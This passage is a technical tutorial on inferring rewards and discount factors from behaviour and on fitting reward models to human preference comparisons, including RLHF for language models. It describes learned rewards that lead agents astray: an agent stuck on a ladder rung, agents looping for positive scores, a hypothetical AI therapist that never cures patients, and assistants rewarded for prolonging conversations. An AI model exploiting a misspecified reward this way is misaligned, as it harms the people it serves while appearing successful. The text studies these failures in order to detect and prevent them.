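Other people with the same rewards and the same discounting may behave differently. Someone who sticks to the original plan exercises, while someone who foresees their change of mind never buys the membership. So an analyst who knows the discount function must also know how the person deals with inconsistent preferences. Skalse and Abate develop three models of how such people behave, and prove that without exponential discounting, even unlimited data on behaviour is generally not enough to identify the correct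 optimal policy. Most of their results cover tasks that end, because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. Algorithms for inferring rewards from hyperbolic discounters already existed, but without a formal account of how much the data could determine.

### Inferring the discount along with the reward

Pitis proposes broadening inverse reinforcement learning to find the R and Γ that together explain the behaviour. This removes the assumption of a constant discount, but adds unknowns to a problem that already had too many solutions. By Theorem 6, for every γ, some reward explains the best policy, so we can't identify the discount by observing that policy. Pitis leaves the proposal for future work.

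Data from several environments can help. If the operator of the improved machine now usually runs it hard, γ must be above 0.6. The fence on the cliff provides a stronger test. Suppose the agent delayed equally often on the high and middle paths before the fence, and mostly stays high after it. Pitis's rewards and multipliers explain both observations, but no constant γ does, because under any constant γ, jumping to the middle is better by the value lost in one delay.

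Choices between rewards at different delays also give information about the discount factor. An experimenter can offer someone a choice between a prize for certain in ten steps and the same prize now with probability p, in a setting where nothing else of value happens. If they are indifferent at p = 0.6, then γ¹⁰ = 0.6 and γ is about 0.95, whatever the prize is worth. Repeating the question with a delay of twenty steps tests whether the discount is constant. They should be indifferent at p = 0.36 if it is, and at about 0.43 if discounting is hyperbolic.

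Yao and colleagues jointly inferred the reward that several experts share and the different discount factors they apply to it. Their example is doctors taking patients off ventilators, where an aggressive approach would imply a lower discount factor. Their algorithms search over combinations of the experts' discount factors and, for each combination, look for a single reward that explains every expert's behaviour. A direct extension of Ng and Russell's method can assign several experts the same discount factor, so Yao and colleagues added a step to keep the factors distinct.

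More experts make the problem easier. In the version with noisy experts, each extra expert adds one equation for every state and action, but only one unknown for every state. Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks with three experts each. They tried all combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed a reward that reproduced all three policies.

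With only two experts in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors allowed such a reward. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. This is closer to a measure of typical error than Skalse and Abate's theorem, though it comes from a single toy problem. In the same task with three experts, the algorithm based on linear programming recovered the order of the discount factors and not their exact values, but its reward still generalised well.

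These results rely on known transition probabilities and experts who follow the assumed model exactly. Each expert has one constant discount factor, so the experiments don't test Pitis's Γ. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm can't reliably learn both a reward and an unrestricted behavioural model from a single set of observations just by preferring the simplest combination. An analyst who wants to infer R and Γ together therefore has to restrict one of them in advance, for example by requiring the same multiplier for all actions of a given type.

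### Checking an inferred reward

An analyst who can't identify the discount can still find out whether it matters for the decision at hand:

1. Choose discount factors that cover the plausible range. Space them by their effective horizons, for example 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.
2. Infer a reward separately for each one. If no reward explains the behaviour at some γ, rule that γ out.
3. Keep each reward with the discount factor used to infer it. Training an agent with the reward from one row and the γ from another brings back the shaping residue.
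4. List the policies that the decision involves, including mediocre ones that a weak learner might produce, and the environments where the agent will work.
5. Rank these policies in each environment, once for every pair of reward and discount factor.
6. If the rankings disagree, find the γ at which they change, and look for an observation that would show which side of it the person is on. For the machine, this means watching the operator use the improved version.
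7. If the rankings agree, test their predictions in an environment that played no part in the inference.

The last step is necessary because every constant discount factor can give the same wrong answer, as happens in the cliff example before the fence is added.

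## Learning the objective from preference comparisons

A designer who cannot write down a reward or demonstrate a task may still recognise good behaviour. For example, most people who cannot do a backflip can tell which of two attempts was better. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, people compare pairs of behaviours, an algorithm fits a *reward model* to their choices, and a developer trains an agent on the model's scores. Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and developers of language models later adopted it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

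The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour a score g and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g(A) − g(B))))

If A scores 5 and B scores 3, a rater should choose A 88% of the time. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 98% if A scores 4 more than B. The algorithm finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, so if 88 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 2. The fit depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

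The formula leaves open what A and B are, and what the score measures.

### What the rater compares

Pitis found that different algorithms had relied on people's comparisons of actions in a given state, segments of trajectories, complete trajectories, or policies. He argues that without further assumptions, preferences over any of these can violate asymmetry, because the same person may prefer A to B on one reading of the question and B to A on another.

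Consider again the courier robot that crosses the frozen lake safely. Suppose that a delivery by road has a utility of 80, a successful crossing has a utility of 100, and the ice breaks one time in ten. If the robot would float and call for help when the ice broke, for a utility of 50, the decision to cross was worth 0.9·100 + 0.1·50 = 95. If it would sink, for a utility of −400, the decision was worth 50. The rater should therefore prefer the ice in the first case and the road in the second, but a recording of the safe crossing looks the same in both. A rater who looks only at the outcome compares 100 with 80 and prefers the ice in both cases.

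Comparing single actions has a similar problem. Jumping from the high path of the cliff has a utility of 70 if the agent continues to the low path and −2 if it gets stuck in the middle, so comparing the jump with staying high (50) requires an assumption about what happens next. Comparing segments also requires an assumption about what happens after they end, and comparing policies requires a starting state.

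Bowling and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning utilities to histories first. They treat the lucky crossing and the plunge through the ice as two separate histories, each with its own utility, and the utility of the crossing policy is the probability-weighted average of the two. Someone rating the lucky crossing doesn't have to imagine what the robot would have done in the water, because that is part of the other history.

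A ranking of histories isn't enough to choose between gambles. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. A consistent rater ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risky action is the better choice only if the win is worth 11. To tell these cases apart, the algorithm needs comparisons between lotteries, or raters whose choices are noisy enough to reveal how much better one outcome is than another.

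Preferences over prospects, Pitis's own candidate, are well defined under his assumptions, but he admits that there is no obvious way to show a prospect to a person. A video shows a single run, while a prospect includes every possible run. The nearest substitute is probably a batch of runs of the same policy from the same state, but a batch of ten has a 90% chance of missing a disaster that happens one time in a hundred. Pitis also suggests that people may find it easier to compare goals than detailed plans. An agent could then use those preferences to choose a goal and pursue it with an MDP built for that goal alone.

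### Sums of rewards and sizes of mistakes

Most reward models assume that raters judge a segment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which adds up how much each action in the segment falls short of the best one:

regret = [V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀,a₀)] + [V*(s₁) − Q*(s₁,a₁)] + …

Each bracket is a one-step loss, like δ in the section on measuring the gap, and a rater should prefer the segment with the lower total. Without chance events, the sum simplifies to

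regret = V*(start) − partial return − V*(end)

so regret also takes into account where the segment begins and ends.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that each will be chosen half the time. The steps away have a regret of 4, because each wastes one step and requires another to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the steps towards the goal. In another example, one car is about to crash into a wall, and another avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has touched the wall.

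Regret also doesn't depend on luck. Buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one are the same decision, so they have the same regret. The regret model resolves the ambiguity about the frozen lake by assuming that the rater judges the decision and supposes that the robot acts optimally afterwards. The model therefore needs raters who can recognise optimal behaviour.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss on comparisons that it had not trained on, where the loss is the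 negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer:

| Model | Test loss | Equivalent probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret is a better predictor, but still a weak one. People could also answer "same", which no model of this form can predict with a low loss. The game had no chance events, so the experiment doesn't show whether people judge the decisions themselves or how lucky the results were.

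With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret and partial-return models both led to near-optimal policies in every test. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which otherwise led to a policy worse than moving at random.

Knox and colleagues also prove that under the partial return model, even unlimited data may not determine the best policy. If the agent received a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, it would avoid the goal forever. But this change adds the same amount to the summed rewards of two segments of equal length, so the model predicts the same choices. When each segment contains only one action, the predictions don't depend on γ either. Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons do identify a reward and a discount factor with the correct set of optimal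 policies.

### What happens when the advantage becomes the reward

That guarantee doesn't extend to the ranking of other policies. Suppose raters judge by regret according to the designer's utilities, and the algorithm learns their standard perfectly. The score of an action is then its optimal advantage. A developer who assumes partial return will mistake this score for a reward and train an agent on it. The optimal advantage differs from the reward of the optimising MDP only by a shaping term, so at the same γ both rank the policies from each state in the same order. Using it lowers the value of every policy that starts in s by U*(s), which is 70 on the high path of the cliff. At γ = 0.9, the values there are:

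| Plan | Utility U | Value in the optimising MDP | Value with the advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Stay one step, then jump | 60 | 60 | −10 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 | −100 |
| Jump to the middle and stay there | −2 | −20 | −90 |

The best policy survives, and the last two plans are in the wrong order under both rewards.

One step of delay loses 10 on either path, so more comparisons of single actions won't correct the order, but comparisons of longer segments could. By the designer's utilities, three steps of delay before jumping lose 17.5 on the high path and 26.4 in the middle. A regret model with a constant γ assigns both delays a regret of 10·(1 + γ + γ²), so it predicts that raters will choose each equally often. If raters choose the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 10, about 71% of them should prefer the delay on the high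 path. That result would show that no constant discount fits their preferences.

In practice, the learned scores also contain errors. Knox and colleagues tested the effect of these errors in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated raters who judged by regret. One agent took the highest-scoring action in each state, and the other treated the scores as rewards to add up over time. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs.

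The direction of these differences depended on the total score of loops, which are paths that return the agent to the same state. If an agent can follow a loop with a positive total, it can keep collecting that score and will never finish an undiscounted task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even when the best policy is to continue. This explanation predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of the 75 runs. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

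An undetermined constant can cause this error. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal, where finishing has a true advantage of 0 and waiting has a true advantage of −0.3. If the fit adds 0.5 to every score, finishing scores 0.5 and waiting scores 0.2 per step. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these scores will wait forever if γ is above 0.6, including when it doesn't discount at all (γ = 1). An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will finish immediately.

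Knox and colleagues recommend adding steps with zero reward to segments that finish early, so that the training data include what happens after a task ends. In their tests, this moved the best score in each state closer to zero, where it would be for a true advantage. Subtracting the best score in each state from every score in that state would make it exactly zero. They advise against this in general because, if raters actually judge by partial return, the subtraction can change which policy is best.

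### When a promising position earns a reward

The advantage is a fairly safe thing to mistake for a reward because it penalises every mistake. It is much more dangerous to reward the agent for being in a position from which success is likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward with value. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, the learned reward is then

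(1 − β)·r + β·V*

where r is the true reward and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. They rank policies by average reward per step, so V* here counts how far future rewards exceed the best possible average.

Their example has three states. The agent usually waits in a *common* state, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to an *instrumental goal*, where it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*. From there it returns to the common state. For M = 20 and ε = 1/15, with the value of the common state set to 0, the numbers are:

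| State | True reward | Value V* |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | M = 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy always moves on and averages 1.12 per step. The worst policy enters the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1. If we write r̂ for the learned reward, an agent that maximises its average will choose the worst policy when both of these conditions hold:

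r̂(instrumental) > r̂(common)

r̂(instrumental) > [r̂(common) + ε·r̂(terminal)] / (1 + ε)

The terminal goal has little weight in the second condition because the agent can rarely reach it. With the numbers in the table, both conditions hold once β exceeds about 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of just over 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst one if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Slight conflation is therefore disastrous only in extreme enough environments, and a β of 0.1 would do no harm at M = 20.

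Ordinary reward learning can produce complete conflation (β = 1). Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Suppose also that the developer assumes they judge by partial return, and fits a reward that depends only on the state. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant.

The learned reward depends as much on whether the model scores actions or only states as on the raters' answers. At the instrumental goal, raters prefer moving on over staying by about 2.1 (18.9 − 16.8). A model that scores actions can represent this as 0 for moving and −2.1 for staying, which are the true advantages. A model that scores only states gives the agent 16.8 for every step it stays.

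The failure comes from adding up the scores over time. If the agent collects each state's score on arrival and maximises only the next one, it correctly moves on, because 18.9 is greater than 16.8. With the same scores, it starts to prefer staying once γ exceeds about 0.11. A score learned from people who already look ahead can therefore work well at γ = 0 and fail badly at a conventional discount factor.

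Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward that is high wherever success seems close. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients for short periods of abstinence, which earn a reward every time, and never builds up to a cure. They caution that real learned rewards are unlikely to match the exact definition they use.

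### Discounting in conversations

A conversation with a language model has two kinds of steps, tokens and turns, and each can have its own discount factor. According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of ChatGPT, Sparrow and similar systems in effect set γ to 0 between turns. Their training treats each response as a separate problem, ignoring its effect on later ones. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, since rewards are normally summed over the whole task. Their account covers systems up to Llama 2 in 2023, so it doesn't show how developers train newer models, especially agents that work through long tasks.

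The model typically generates a response one token at a time and receives a score after the last token. Lee and Ryu's work on undiscounted training covers this case, and Ayoub and colleagues used γ = 1 as the baseline for their experiments on shorter reasoning. At γ = 1, the length of a response doesn't affect its value unless the score depends on length.

Whether γ = 0 between turns causes harm depends on what the score measures. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The assistant can guess, for an immediate reward of 7 and a follow-up worth 6, or ask for clarification, for an immediate reward of 5 and a follow-up worth 10. If the scores are rewards, an agent with γ = 0 guesses, and only one with γ above 0.5 asks. If raters have already taken the follow-up into account, as the regret model assumes, and do not discount it, they compare totals of 13 for guessing and 15 for asking. Guessing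 then has an advantage of −2 and asking has an advantage of 0, so the agent asks at every γ, including 0.

Knox and colleagues prefer this second reading because it explains why the method works well in practice. But under this reading, raters must foresee the rest of the conversation and assume the assistant will handle it perfectly. If the real assistant would fail to use the user's clarification and give the same follow-up worth 6, guessing was the better choice.

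A single score per response also leaves out information that a developer may need later:

- **How much later turns matter.** Comparisons of single responses fit every γ equally well. Under partial return γ never enters the prediction, and under regret each γ has an optimising MDP with the same advantages.
- **The level of the score.** When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 3 to the scores of all responses to that prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless at γ = 0. But if a developer adds up scores over a conversation, a positive average rewards the assistant for prolonging it and a negative one rewards it for ending it early.
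- **Where the fault lies.** With γ = 1 and one score at the end, every token in a response has the same return. The algorithm has to work out from other responses which tokens caused a low score.

A developer who wants to train on whole conversations therefore needs comparisons that span several turns. Knox and colleagues suggest fitting these with the regret model, but the known method must re-estimate the optimal advantage whenever the reward changes, which is difficult for language models.

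### Checks on a learned objective

These checks are easiest in a small test environment where the designer can compute the utilities:

1. Tell raters whether to judge the decision or the outcome, and what to assume about the agent's later behaviour. Include some pairs in which a reckless action happened to succeed, to see whether they follow the instruction.
2. Add the same opening to both clips in a pair. If this changes the raters' choice, their preferences violate the condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness, and the state or the clip needs to include more history.
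3. Fit a partial-return model and a regret model to the same choices, and compare their losses on new pairs with the coin toss's 0.69.
4. Include segments of different lengths that contain the same mistake at every step, like the delays on the two paths of the cliff. If a constant discount fails to predict the choices, estimate a separate multiplier for each type of step.
5. Look for loops with a positive total score, and for states that score highly just before the goal. Let a trained agent run for much longer than the clips that raters saw, since an agent on the top rung of a ladder looks successful for the first few seconds.
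6. Compare an agent that takes the highest-scoring action with agents trained on the same scores at several discount factors. If they behave differently, find out whether the scores are rewards, advantages or values before choosing γ.
7. Ask raters to compare a few mediocre policies directly, using batches of runs from the same starting state, and check the learned ranking against their answers. Comparisons of single actions can identify the best policy and still put these in the wrong order.
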